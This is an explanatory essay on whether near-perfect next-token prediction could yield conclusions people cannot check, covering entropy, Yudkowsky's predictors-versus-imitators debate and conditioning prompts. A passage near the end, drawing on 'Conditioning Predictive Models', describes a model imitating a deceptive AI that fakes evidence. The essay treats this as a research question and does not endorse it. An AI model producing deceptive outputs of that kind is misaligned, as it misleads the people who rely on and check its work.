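# Would superhuman next-token prediction reach conclusions that people cannot check or understand?

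## Next-token prediction, checking and understanding

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, on next-token prediction. The model receives the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens of text, much of it written by people, and each time adjusts the model slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model learns whatever grammar, chemistry or French history helps it predict, without anyone programming these in.

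Fairly small models already predict the next token better than people do. It is less clear whether a model that predicted far better than these would reach conclusions that no person could, and whether people could tell which of those conclusions were right.

### Tokens, log loss and the entropy floor

A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used a small open model with a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. Its tokens average 4.79 characters on ordinary web text. At every position in a text, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these 100,278 probabilities add up to 1. After "The capital of France is", a decent model puts most of its probability on "Paris", a little on words like "a" or "located", and very little on each of the rest.

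The score for such a list depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This score, called the log loss, is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability and is measured in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/1,024 gives a loss of 10 bits, since 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. The loss is zero if all the probability was on the right token and infinite if it was all on a wrong one.

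This scoring rule favors probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs. If a phrase continues one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time, a model that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.88 bits. An overconfident model that gives 99% to the more common continuation and 1% to the other has an average loss of about 2 bits.

Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average log loss in bits, so lower is better. If a model has log losses of 1 bit and 10 bits on two tokens, the average is 5.5 bits and the perplexity is about 45. This means the model did as well as if it had been choosing among 45 equally likely tokens.

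Some of a text is beyond prediction by anyone. If a page records the flips of a fair coin, the best possible predictor says 1/2 every time and pays 1 bit per flip for as long as the page goes on. Entropy is the name for this unavoidable part, averaged over everything a source of text might produce. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, use the standard way of writing the split:

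average log loss = entropy of the source + the predictor's excess

The excess is never negative, so entropy is a floor. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described entropy as the number of binary digits per letter needed to encode a text as efficiently as possible. A good predictor is therefore also a good compressor. Mazor and colleagues show that a well-known coding method turns any language model into a compressor whose files are at most 2 bits longer than the model's total log loss on the text.

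The floor on prediction loss for English is still uncertain. Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, had a person guess a book letter by letter. When the person could see the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. Shannon used the pattern of guesses to estimate the entropy at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, whereas choosing blindly among 26 letters and a space would take 4.76 bits. Language models give similar figures. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran a model with 70 billion parameters on 925 short stories from Reddit and got an average loss of about 3.7 bits per token, or very roughly 1 bit per character. They found lower figures for children's stories and higher ones for poetry, so the floor depends on the kind of English text.

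But a model's loss only shows that the lowest achievable loss is no higher than that, because the text may hold regularities that the model missed. When Scheibner and colleagues gave models longer stretches of a web page as context, the loss per character was still falling slowly at 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Only poetry seemed to reach a plateau. They don't rule out an old conjecture that the entropy per character approaches zero as a text gets longer.

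The entropy floor assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power. A good pseudorandom generator, of the sort cryptographers use, is a short program that turns a secret starting value into a long string of digits, so in principle almost all of the string is predictable. But the digits look random to anyone who has neither the starting value nor an enormous amount of computing time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (January 2026) builds a theory in which the line between structure and randomness depends on the observer's computing power. Mazor and colleagues prove a related result. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), as most cryptographers believe, then for some sources every efficient predictor stays far above the floor, by an amount that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. So for a real machine, "almost perfect" may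 have to mean close to the best that its computing power permits, which on some texts is far from the entropy.

### Two meanings of superhuman prediction

A model is usually considered better than people at next-token prediction if its average log loss on ordinary text is lower than theirs. Language models are well past that threshold, as Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) reported in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*.

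A near-perfect predictor, which is so far hypothetical, would have a loss close to the lowest that the text allows on every kind of token, including the few that are very hard to predict. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the example of a list, probably somewhere on the internet, in which each line has a large number followed by its two prime factors. Whoever typed the list could start from the primes and multiply them, but a predictor is given the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes.

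A model can predict text far better than people on average by doing better on set phrases, punctuation and the names of minor footballers, while doing no better than they do on tokens that depend on a long calculation or an undiscovered fact. Suppose a model's loss on a 1,000-token article averages 3.7 bits per token, or 3,700 bits in total. One token gives the outcome of an experiment, and the model assigns it a probability of 1/1,024, for a loss of 10 bits. A second model, identical except that it has worked out how the experiment would go, assigns that token a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. Its total loss is 9 bits lower, so its average improves by about a quarter of one per cent.

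That makes the average a weak guide to what people worry about. It still matters, because once a model predicts the easy tokens as well as it can, it can improve only on the hard ones. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay argued at length over his claim that the prediction task is harder than being a human. One of them pointed out that the comparison depends on how well the task is done, since predicting the internet *almost perfectly* is clearly harder than functioning as a typical person, but predicting it somewhat well might not be.

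### Base models and the systems people use

A model trained only on next-token prediction is called a base model. Very few members of the public use one. Given a question, a base model produces a likely continuation, which could be an answer or, as on an exam paper, more questions.

Developers turn a next-token predictor into a product with further training, much of it reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, which is then scored. A program might compare the answer to a sum with the right answer, or people (or a model that imitates their preferences) might say which of two replies they like better. The training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whether or not a human author would have written them. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (2026), the company's reasoning models also learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long internal chain of thought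 before they answer, in which they try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. Some products now always include this step. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that users of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month, cannot turn the reasoning off.

Even the training text is no longer purely human. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens and lists synthetic text and the prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning alongside prose, code and mathematics. The finished system can also use tools. Anthropic's tests for the Opus 5 system card included searching for information, operating a computer and coordinating several agents on one job.

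When a 2026 system proves a theorem, the proof is not direct evidence of what prediction alone can do. The success might be due entirely to reinforcement learning, or to long written reasoning combined with a program that rejected failed attempts. It might also be due in good part to prediction, if the later training mostly brought out what the base model had already learned. The proof alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Failures are just as ambiguous, because a refusal or a bad answer may result from the later training.

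Nobody sells a model trained only to predict human text, but developers still start from one. Anthropic, for example, describes Claude Opus 4.7 as first pretrained on large datasets "to acquire language capabilities" and then put through substantial further training. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay concluded in 2024 that the question of a model trained only on prediction had become academic, which therefore seems half right. The stage of training an answer came from also hardly matters to whether people can check and understand it.

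Calling a model "just a next-token predictor" also confuses the task that shaped it with the computation inside it. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this with evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing long division is thinking about neither. By the same reasoning, knowing that a model was trained to predict tells us little about how simple or elaborate its methods are. The comparison refutes the idea that a predictor can only shuffle word frequencies, but it doesn't show how capable any particular predictor is.

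### Checking is one thing, understanding another

Checking a conclusion means establishing that it is true, by any means. Understanding it means knowing why it is true, well enough to explain it and use its ideas elsewhere. People often do both together, but they can also check a conclusion without understanding it.

People can check a claim without understanding why it is true. Someone whose internet connection has died hears that unplugging the router for thirty seconds will restore it, tries it, and finds that it works. Most people who do this have no idea why it works. It is also possible to understand a claim long before anyone can check it. Suppose a homeowner hears that a young oak planted close to the house will crack the wall in forty years, because the roots will draw water out of the clay, the clay will shrink, and the foundation will sink on that side. The homeowner can follow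 each step and explain it to the neighbours, but can't check for decades whether this tree will crack this wall.

People have several ways to check, and they differ in how much they ask of the person doing it.

The most demanding way to check a conclusion is to follow every step of the argument or calculation behind it. The checker doesn't have to trust whoever produced the argument, but needs competence and time, and more time for longer arguments. Following every step doesn't guarantee understanding. Mathematics students regularly confirm each line of a proof without understanding why the theorem holds.

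An easier way to check an answer is to run a program on a certificate, which is extra information supplied with the answer to make checking easy. Finding two smaller factors of 8,051 may take a person a while, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. With numbers of many hundreds of digits, finding the factors is hopeless for any ordinary computer running any published method, while multiplying them still takes an instant. A formal proof, written in a computer language that lets a program check every step, works similarly, though people still have to make sure that the statement it proves is the one they meant.

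In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had worked with Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a survey of that month's AI news, reports that the proof has four pages of explanation and about 17 million lines of code, and that outside parties had confirmed the formal verification but human mathematicians had not yet reviewed the proof. Reading the code at one line per second without stopping would take more than six months.

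Many claims have no certificate, so people can only check them by waiting for the outcome, as they do with weather forecasts. This works badly when they have to decide before the outcome is known, and worse when acting on a wrong answer does irreversible harm. A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate. Rain after a 70% forecast, for example, is consistent with a good forecaster and with many bad ones.

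The only remaining reason to trust the system is its track record. Most people trust a surgeon or a chess program on this basis, and reasonably so. But a track record only covers questions whose answers somebody could eventually check. Even if a system has been right on ten thousand of those, it takes a further assumption to believe it on questions nobody can check, which are the ones that matter most if machines go beyond people.

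Next-token predictions are very easy to check by comparing them with the token that actually comes next. But this only shows whether the model predicted the text, and the text may be wrong. A model scores very well if it gives high probability to a popular mistake just before an author makes it.

### Three questions

Suppose a model has the introduction and methods of a report on a drug trial and must predict the results. Would training for prediction lead it to predict them better than any of the researchers could have before the trial? *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), a newsletter essay, argues that the intelligence of human authors doesn't limit how well a model can predict, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. But the absence of that limit doesn't show that any real model exceeds human ability.

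Suppose that one does, and a doctor asks it whether the drug works. Its answer might give the conclusion it had reached, or it might resemble what people usually write about such drugs. A conversation is a different text from a results section, so good prediction of the results section doesn't obviously guarantee that the answer would contain that conclusion.

If the straight answer comes, people could at least check it by running the trial, and they might end up certain that the drug works without knowing how. The Riemann proof, if it holds up, is similar. People can see its conclusion and a program has checked the steps, but whether anyone can learn from it why the hypothesis is true will depend on mathematicians who have not yet read it.

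## What near-perfect prediction would require

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the common assumption that a model trained on human writing can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. The post describes the reasoning behind this assumption. A model could predict human text by modelling the humans who write it, so it seems to have no use for knowledge that no human has. For example, nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it isn't in the training text, and a model would gain nothing by working it out.

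Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, published *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* in April 2023 to answer this kind of argument. He claims that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Skilled engineers at Google had told one commenter the opposite, then gave up that view when he described one of Yudkowsky's examples to them. But the examples vary a lot in how much we can learn from them about real models.

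### Factoring as a prediction task

The clearest example is the list of products and their prime factors. Suppose a line begins with 3127, both primes have two digits, and the writer puts them in random order. There are 21 two-digit primes, so a predictor that ignores the product gives each a probability of 1/21, and its loss on the first prime is about 4.4 bits. A predictor that can factor 3127 into 53 × 59 gives each of those two primes a probability of 1/2, and its loss is 1 bit. Once the first prime is given, a predictor can find the second by division.

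A predictor can also do part of the factoring. Neither prime is larger than 97, so neither can be smaller than 3127/97, or about 32. That rules out seven of the 21 candidates and lowers the loss to 3.8 bits. Dividing 3127 by 37 leaves a remainder, which rules out 37 and lowers the loss to 3.7 bits. Training works by small improvements, so it could lead a model to learn the factoring step by step.

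If each prime is instead 512 bits long, or about 154 decimal digits, there are roughly 2^502 primes of that length. A predictor that can only guess loses about 502 bits on the first one, and a predictor that can factor still loses 1 bit, so the gap is about 500 bits. The size of the product helps by a bit or so, as before, but ruling out a trillion candidates by division now lowers the loss by less than 10^-138 bits. The best published methods also give no part of the answer until the end of an enormous calculation, so a model that had learned nine tenths of such a method would predict no better than one that had learned none.

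Such lines are also rare. Suppose a training set of 10 trillion tokens, with an average loss of 3.7 bits per token, contains 1,000 of them. Factoring every one would save 500,000 bits out of 37 trillion, or about one part in 74 million. If the training repeats the same lines, a model could save as much by memorising the primes, which wouldn't help it with a new product. A commenter on the essay expected this to happen with very hard sequences in general, since a model can also improve on a "sea of easier sequences".

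Yudkowsky says that GPT won't succeed at this with large primes. He only wants to show that a predictor may have to be more intelligent than whoever or whatever produced the text. His other example is a list of hashes and plaintexts. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random, and as far as anyone knows, it is hard to reverse. Whoever makes the list starts with the plaintext and computes the hash, but a predictor that sees the hash first has to find the plaintext. Anyone could then check its answer by hashing it.

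In both cases the writer's task is easier than the predictor's because the text presents things in a different order from the one in which the writer worked them out. Tom Shlomi, another commenter, pointed out that this is common, since texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If the training text listed the outputs of many logic circuits before their inputs, a perfect predictor could find an input for any output, and so solve a huge class of search problems that have no known fast solution. He thought that even a GPT-9 almost certainly wouldn't do this, because of limits on training and model design.

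Yudkowsky also says that generating a realistic text takes less intelligence than predicting a particular one. This is true only if the generator can choose the whole text. If the hash is already on the page, a convincing continuation has to match it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar objection in the comments, saying that completing a given text in a human-looking way is even harder than predicting it.

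### The processes behind the text

Many texts report things that their writers could not have predicted. Yudkowsky mentions the results sections of scientific papers, and news stories about events that perhaps no human was smart enough to foresee. One reader of *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* noted that if researchers could predict their results, they wouldn't need to run the experiment. Yudkowsky also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said more generally that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes "of which the text is a shadow".

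Those processes include much more than human minds. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggests imagining that the entire universe wrote the internet, and that humans are just the part that touches the keyboard. For example, the internet has many records of games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. A human may have posted the records, but Stockfish chose the moves, so a model that played chess at that level would predict them better.

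The newsletter essay *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives an example it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors facing a new disease write down what happens to their patients. A bat farmer comes in with a cough, and later the doctor adds that he has a fever. The doctor can record the fever without understanding the disease, but a model has to predict it from the earlier text. A weak model predicts "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To do much better, a model needs something like a theory of the disease.

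This seems a better guide than the primes to what training might produce, because training can reward partial knowledge. A model lowers its loss a little by learning that bat farmers are more likely to get a fever, a little more by learning that the fever usually starts on the third day, and more again by learning which drug prevents it.

A model might still learn how doctors write but very little about the disease. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a paper about building an honest AI from a predictor, assumes that with enough data, facts about the world will play a central part in the explanations that fit the text best. Its reason is that one fact can explain many texts. If a compound is poisonous, that fact explains what people write about it in laboratory reports, court records and safety warnings, in every language, while an explanation based on writing habits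 has to treat each of these separately. This assumption is plausible, but the paper doesn't prove it.

### Errors and invented words

Authors also make mistakes, and a good predictor has to predict those too. Suppose a student adds fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms, and so writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The student needs only that one bad rule, but a model that predicts many students' homework has to work out from earlier answers which rule each student follows. It also has to be able to apply the correct rule, because some students use it. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays you and guesses which errors you would make, though she may not be error-prone herself.

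Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, replied that the easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the same faulty process, and that predicting random errors is like predicting lottery numbers. He is right about the student's fractions, because the bad rule is simple to apply. But a model that can apply the bad rule may also be able to apply the correct one, so its errors in one text don't show the limits of its ability.

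In one of the essay's examples, a person asked to make up some words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." Yudkowsky imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading everything the person has ever posted on social media, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. Its loss would be 2.3 bits, compared with 23.5 bits for a blind guess among all five-letter strings. Although the speaker made up "mongo" without effort, predicting it would require a detailed picture of what was in the speaker's head.

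Kulveit objected that a mind like this is so far beyond anything we can imagine building that our intuitions about it will only confuse us. A predictor with limited resources would hardly use them on strings that look random. I think he is right about this example. The example also assumes that the speaker's posts contain enough information to reach 20%. If the speaker said "mongo" because of a song on the radio that morning, even an unlimited intelligence might not reach that figure from the posts.

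### Does a harder task make a more capable model?

Yudkowsky calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's training task is harder than being an actual human. Critics in the comments thought that the comparison made little sense and that we would learn little about GPT from the claim even if it were true.

Christiano gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors game in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, which is in a sense much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted move and picks at random still wins a third of the time, an unimpressive result. We therefore can't judge a player's ability from the difficulty of the game without knowing their score. Kulveit makes the same point by offering a reader a million dollars to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP,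 a famous unsolved problem in computer science. A hard task and a large reward don't make the reader any smarter.

Kulveit also argued that human brains face an equally open-ended task. The brain constantly predicts what the senses will report, and predicting perfectly what reaches the eye would require understanding almost everything in the observable universe. The physicists who found the Higgs boson had to predict detector readings after enormous numbers of particle collisions. Kulveit concluded that whether GPT's task is harder than being a human depends on how well each is done. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* later made a similar comparison, describing the brain as a predictor of the next piece of sense data.

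One reader answered that he had spent his five minutes in a quiet room thinking about his reply, and had predicted his own sensory input very well without proving anything. Closing his eyes made it even easier. People can choose much of what they have to predict and a model in training can't, but this difference doesn't make the comparison of difficulty valid.

Yudkowsky then restated his claim more narrowly, saying that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He said he had meant only to rebut the idea that a model trained to imitate human text can't get smarter than the text. A later reviewer complained that the essay still reads as a stronger claim. Another reader defended it as a point about the direction of training. A model that predicts results sections as well as a human expert can still lower its loss by predicting them better, so the pressure to improve doesn't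 stop at the human level. Kulveit had accepted this conclusion from the start and objected only to the comparison with being human.

The essay also concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do, given how different their task is. Kulveit thought a system with limited resources might arrive at the same shortcuts as people, or might predict what people write by very inhuman means. So the difficulty of the task doesn't tell us whether people could follow a strong predictor's reasoning.

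### Randomness in the text

Even a near-perfect predictor can't avoid loss from randomness. Suppose a drug cures each patient with a probability of 30%, independently of the others, and a report gives the number cured out of 40. A predictor that uses the exact 30% rate still has an average loss of about 3.6 bits on that number. A predictor with no information about the drug, which spreads its probability evenly over the numbers from 0 to 40, has a loss of about 5.4 bits. Using the exact cure rate, which is what a doctor would want to learn from the report, therefore reduces the average loss by less than 2 bits.

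It isn't clear how much of the news is random in this way. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study of prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on box-office revenue. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, argues that human forecasts may already be close to the best possible. If he is right, a near-perfect predictor would predict the news only slightly better than the best people do.

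Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond top humans. He points out that sports leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep their games uncertain, so even small gains in predicting them may be hard to achieve. Adding the teams' win-loss records to a model that used only which team was at home improved the error measure by 0.8 percentage points. The market improved on that model by another 0.4 points, half as much. According to the blog's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. So far, that fits both Alexander's view and the view that they won't go far beyond top humans.

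### Circumstances the text leaves out

Some tokens are determined by facts that aren't in the text. If a letter announcing a birth says "We've decided to call her", the parents have already chosen the name, and the baby's grandparents may know it. A model that has only the letter can't do much better than assign each girl's name a probability based on how common it is.

*When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026) lists influences on what people write besides the preceding words, including events, goals, beliefs and social context. It adds that training shows a model only the continuation that occurred, not the full range of possible ones. The model therefore has to learn an average over circumstances that aren't in its input.

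*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) describes communication in a way that lets us measure what is missing. A speaker intends a meaning M and produces an utterance U. The speaker and the listener share a context C, which covers everything else, such as who they are and what they said earlier. The value of the context is

I(M; C | U) = H(M | U) − H(M | U, C)

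H stands for entropy, so the first term on the right is the listener's uncertainty about the meaning after hearing only the words, and the second is the uncertainty left when the listener also knows the context. Suppose someone says "He did it", and "he" is equally likely to be either of two brothers. The words leave 1 bit of uncertainty. Seeing which brother the speaker is pointing at removes that bit, but a transcript doesn't record the pointing.

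A more intelligent predictor can't recover information that has left no trace, but it can make better use of faint clues. If the letter about the baby mentions an adored great-aunt Edith, a clever predictor will raise the probability of "Edith" as the baby's name. Nobody knows how many such clues ordinary text contains, so it is hard to say how accurate prediction could become. Giving the model more to read also raises the limit, since one earlier letter from the same family might contain the name.

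### Computation per token

Human authors can spend days on a paragraph, but a language model has a fixed amount of computation for each token, because it passes the text through a number of layers that its designers set in advance. Yudkowsky gave the number of serial steps in GPT-4 as 200 "or however many layers it's got". In those steps it has to predict each token of a rap verse that may have taken someone an hour to write.

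Hashes show this limit most clearly when the plaintext comes first, because the plaintext then fully determines the hash through a known algorithm. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. For a short text, the algorithm has 64 rounds, and each round needs the result of the one before. If a model runs out of layers just before the end, its loss on the hash is close to the full 256 bits, compared with zero if it completes the calculation. One of the essay's commenters reported that GPT, when asked to hash a word, produced a string with the right length and the right kind of characters that was otherwise nonsense.

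A model can partly get around the limit per token by using earlier tokens to prepare for later ones. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that training shapes the computation on earlier tokens so that it helps with later ones. For example, a model reading a long sum can start adding before it reaches the equals sign. But as the model reads, results pass only from lower layers to higher ones, so a longer text allows more calculations in parallel without allowing a chain of steps longer than the stack of layers.

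Written reasoning removes this restriction. When a model writes down an intermediate result, the result enters again at the first layer, and the model can continue from there. With enough tokens and few enough errors, it could work through the 64 rounds. It can't do this during training on prediction, because the next token is whatever the author wrote, and authors usually leave out their rough work. Models get much of their practice at written reasoning from reinforcement learning. McGoldrick explains in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (2026) that during this training, they learn from new text they write themselves.

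An old objection to relying on long written reasoning is that, however well a model predicts human text, each token it writes takes it a little further from the text it learned from. One of the essay's commenters credited this objection to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. In 2023, ChatGPT would analyse a chess game, claim that one side had lost its queen when it hadn't, and then continue as if this were true. Others replied that people make such mistakes too and correct them. OpenAI says its newer reasoning models have also learned to correct their mistakes, so the objection is weaker than it was in 2023. Still, no feasible amount of written reasoning would let a model factor the product of two 512-bit primes by a published method.

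### From the objective to a trained model

Training a model to predict text doesn't limit it to human ability if the text reports things that people couldn't have predicted, but it might with other text. A commenter called titotal imagined a GPT trained only on chess games between humans. It would learn to predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, but the chess engine Stockfish would still beat it easily. That seems right if the model plays the move it thinks most likely, since it would predict Carlsen less accurately if it chose better moves that he would miss.

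Whether trained models will exceed the human level is a separate question. One sceptic objected that Yudkowsky's examples assume current designs could become extremely good at prediction, and said Yudkowsky needed to show that this was plausible. A defender replied that a system could be dangerous without being able to reverse a hash. Both points seem fair to me. Identifying a new disease from case notes would require far less than near-perfect prediction, but only tests on real models can show whether they do it.

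Christiano also asked how a model would make its predictions, which the objective does not specify. A model could predict the outcome of a news story directly, or it could predict what a person would write while thinking the story through and reach an outcome that way. If the second method works better, much of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps of human thought, and people have a better chance of following its reasoning. He wrote that a model near the limit of prediction would have almost no use for such copying. But he expected AI to transform the world well before it got near that limit, so which method works better would remain an empirical question.

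## Why a predictor may not say what it has worked out

Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Imagine a near-perfect predictor of human text, trained only to predict, on text written before anyone had proved the conjecture. If someone gives it a page headed "A Proof of Goldbach's Conjecture" to continue, it will most likely write a false proof, even if it is able to find a real one.

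The web has many pages with titles like this, often by amateurs, and none of them contains a proof. The model can't be sure who wrote the new page, so its prediction is an average over the possible authors:

P(next token) = sum over authors of P(author | text so far) × P(next token | author, text so far)

If a predictor gives a 1 in 10,000 probability that the author has a real proof, its prediction will be almost entirely what authors without one would write. A model that always continued with the real proof would have a much higher loss on such pages.

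The model would learn to find proofs by predicting other documents, such as papers that solved open problems. That ability would also help it predict arguments about bad proofs. Suppose an amateur posts an attempted proof on a forum, and an expert replies that step 4 assumes the conclusion. The model has to put a high probability on the faulty step when it predicts the post, then find the fault to predict the reply. So it can write a mistake and correct it a few lines later, because it is now predicting a different person.

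To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the page and runs the model again. Each new token is evidence about the author. Once a line of an attempted proof confuses primes with odd numbers, the author is very unlikely to be competent, and the rest of the page will probably be just as bad. One run in 10,000 might produce a real proof, which somebody would have to find. Always taking the most probable token wouldn't help, because the most probable author doesn't have a proof.

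Existing models show a milder version of this. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that base models can write high-quality code but often don't, because such code isn't always the most probable continuation.

### Simulated authors

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed thinking of a model like GPT as a simulator, and of the people in its text as things it simulates. The same laws of physics govern good and bad students in an exam, and nobody judges those laws by the bad students' answers. Similarly, if a model writes a failed proof of Goldbach's conjecture, the failure shows the limits of the simulated author but little about the model.

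*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) hypothesizes that training on prediction teaches models to simulate speakers, because a speaker's values and style persist from one document to the next and inferring them makes the text easier to predict. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, think simulating one author at a time wouldn't be enough, because what people write depends on what is going on around them. They expect a strong model to represent the author's surroundings in some detail and the rest of the world more roughly.

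Yudkowsky ended *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* by denying that GPTs are simulators. He compares a GPT to an actress, who can play an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. He thinks inferring who is talking is much harder than playing that person.

Both views lead us to expect a false proof on the Goldbach page, but they differ on where the model's ability lies. If it lies mostly in the authors the model can simulate, we could get a better proof by having it simulate a better mathematician. If it lies in the inference, the model may have abilities that none of its simulated authors have, and we couldn't get it to use them by choosing a different human author for it to simulate.

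One of Yudkowsky's readers used hashes to show how prediction can differ from simulation. Suppose a page gives a hash and then the phrase it came from. A model trained to produce realistic pages could choose a phrase without writing it down, compute its hash, and then write the hash followed by the phrase. But prediction training doesn't reward this, because the chosen phrase would almost never be the one on the real page, so the model learns to write a random string and then an unrelated phrase. Another reader objected that training might reward the method slightly if the phrase was easy to guess. Similarly, a mathematician finds a proof before writing the paper's abstract, but the model writes an abstract that announces a proof before it has one.

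It's hard to tell from a mistake alone whether the model had the correct information. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. They also describe a real case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed in its written reasoning that this was correct but began its answer with "No" before correcting itself. Their best guess is that training left the model with two conflicting pictures of the assistant, one knowledgeable and the other inclined to answer "No" to simple arithmetic questions.

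### Prompts that imply a better author

Hubinger and colleagues treat a prompt as an observation. The model infers what sort of world would contain this text and continues it accordingly, so a user can try to write a prompt that describes a world in which the answer is good.

Suppose the Goldbach page also has the header of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Suppose too that one real proof in ten would have this header, and that one failed attempt in 10,000 has it because somebody pasted it on. The header is then 1,000 times as common on real proofs, and the probability that the page contains a real proof rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11. Endorsements from well-known mathematicians would raise it further. But the prompt shows only that the page has the header, not that the journal accepted the proof, so the pasted headers limit how much the evidence is worth.

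Hubinger and colleagues tried something similar with a version of GPT-3.5. When the prompt was the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that unfortunately there was no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation), the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. The passage they print promises a set of principles but doesn't give any, and they say they don't know whether this was the model's best attempt. The test used one sample per prompt and a model that had already had further training, so it's weak evidence about base models.

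Another idea is to give the page a future date. If mathematicians will have proved the conjecture by 2050, a page from 2050 might contain the proof. But a model has never seen text from the future, though it has seen plenty of text that people wrote in the present and dated in the future. Hubinger and colleagues asked a GPT-3.5 model to judge whether newspaper articles were authentic. It often accepted an article with an earlier date but rejected the same article when it was dated after 2022, though it might reject the article for 2050 and accept it again for 2100. They weakly believe that the model treated text about the future as fiction. They also removed an earlier example in which a future date improved an answer, because further tests left them unsure that the effect was real. Training on text with reliable date labels might help.

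A prompt can also fail because it is implausibly impressive. The model might take a textbook with a dozen glowing endorsements for an April Fools' joke and continue it as one. Or it might infer that it is reading a prompt, and then the most likely continuation could be more of the prompt.

None of this makes the resulting proof easier to check, unless the prompt asks for a different kind of document. If the prompt were the start of a file in Lean, a language for formal proofs, a computer could check whatever followed. But people also write Lean files with proofs missing, and the most likely file states the conjecture followed by the word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof.

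### When the likeliest author is a machine

If a prompt implies ability beyond that of any person, the model may infer that the author isn't a person. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess, whose players would almost certainly have been human in 1990 but computers in 2022. Similarly, training text that described machines proving difficult theorems would give a model some evidence that a proof of Goldbach's conjecture came from a machine.

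More evidence that the proof is good doesn't make a human author more likely relative to an AI. If the model rates a real proof as four times as likely to come from an AI as from a person, a journal's approval makes a real proof from either source more probable but leaves the ratio at about four to one.

Hubinger and colleagues worry that the model might then imitate an AI that wants to deceive its readers. Suppose the model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to such an AI existing, and the AI could fake any evidence a prompt might mention. If a prompt describes evidence that had a one-in-a-billion chance of arising without deception, deception becomes a thousand times more likely than an ordinary explanation. Even a model that isn't superintelligent could cause harm by writing its best guess at what a deceptive AI would write. The argument is theoretical and depends on the model giving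 weight to such remote possibilities.

They consider accepting only proofs that a computer can check, but expect this to help little because almost none of the outputs people want from a powerful AI can take that form. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture is one exception. In general, they think careful prompts might safely elicit anything that some conceivable group of humans could do. Asking for more than that more or less guarantees that the model will predict an AI's answer.

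### A real advance or a good imitation

Suppose the predictor has written thirty pages of mathematics under the journal's header. The lemmas look sensible and the citations are right. A reader who can't prove the conjecture has no quick way to tell whether the proof is correct, because a near-perfect predictor imitates strong mathematicians' failed attempts as faithfully as their successes. Such attempts can fool experts. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood pointed out the error.

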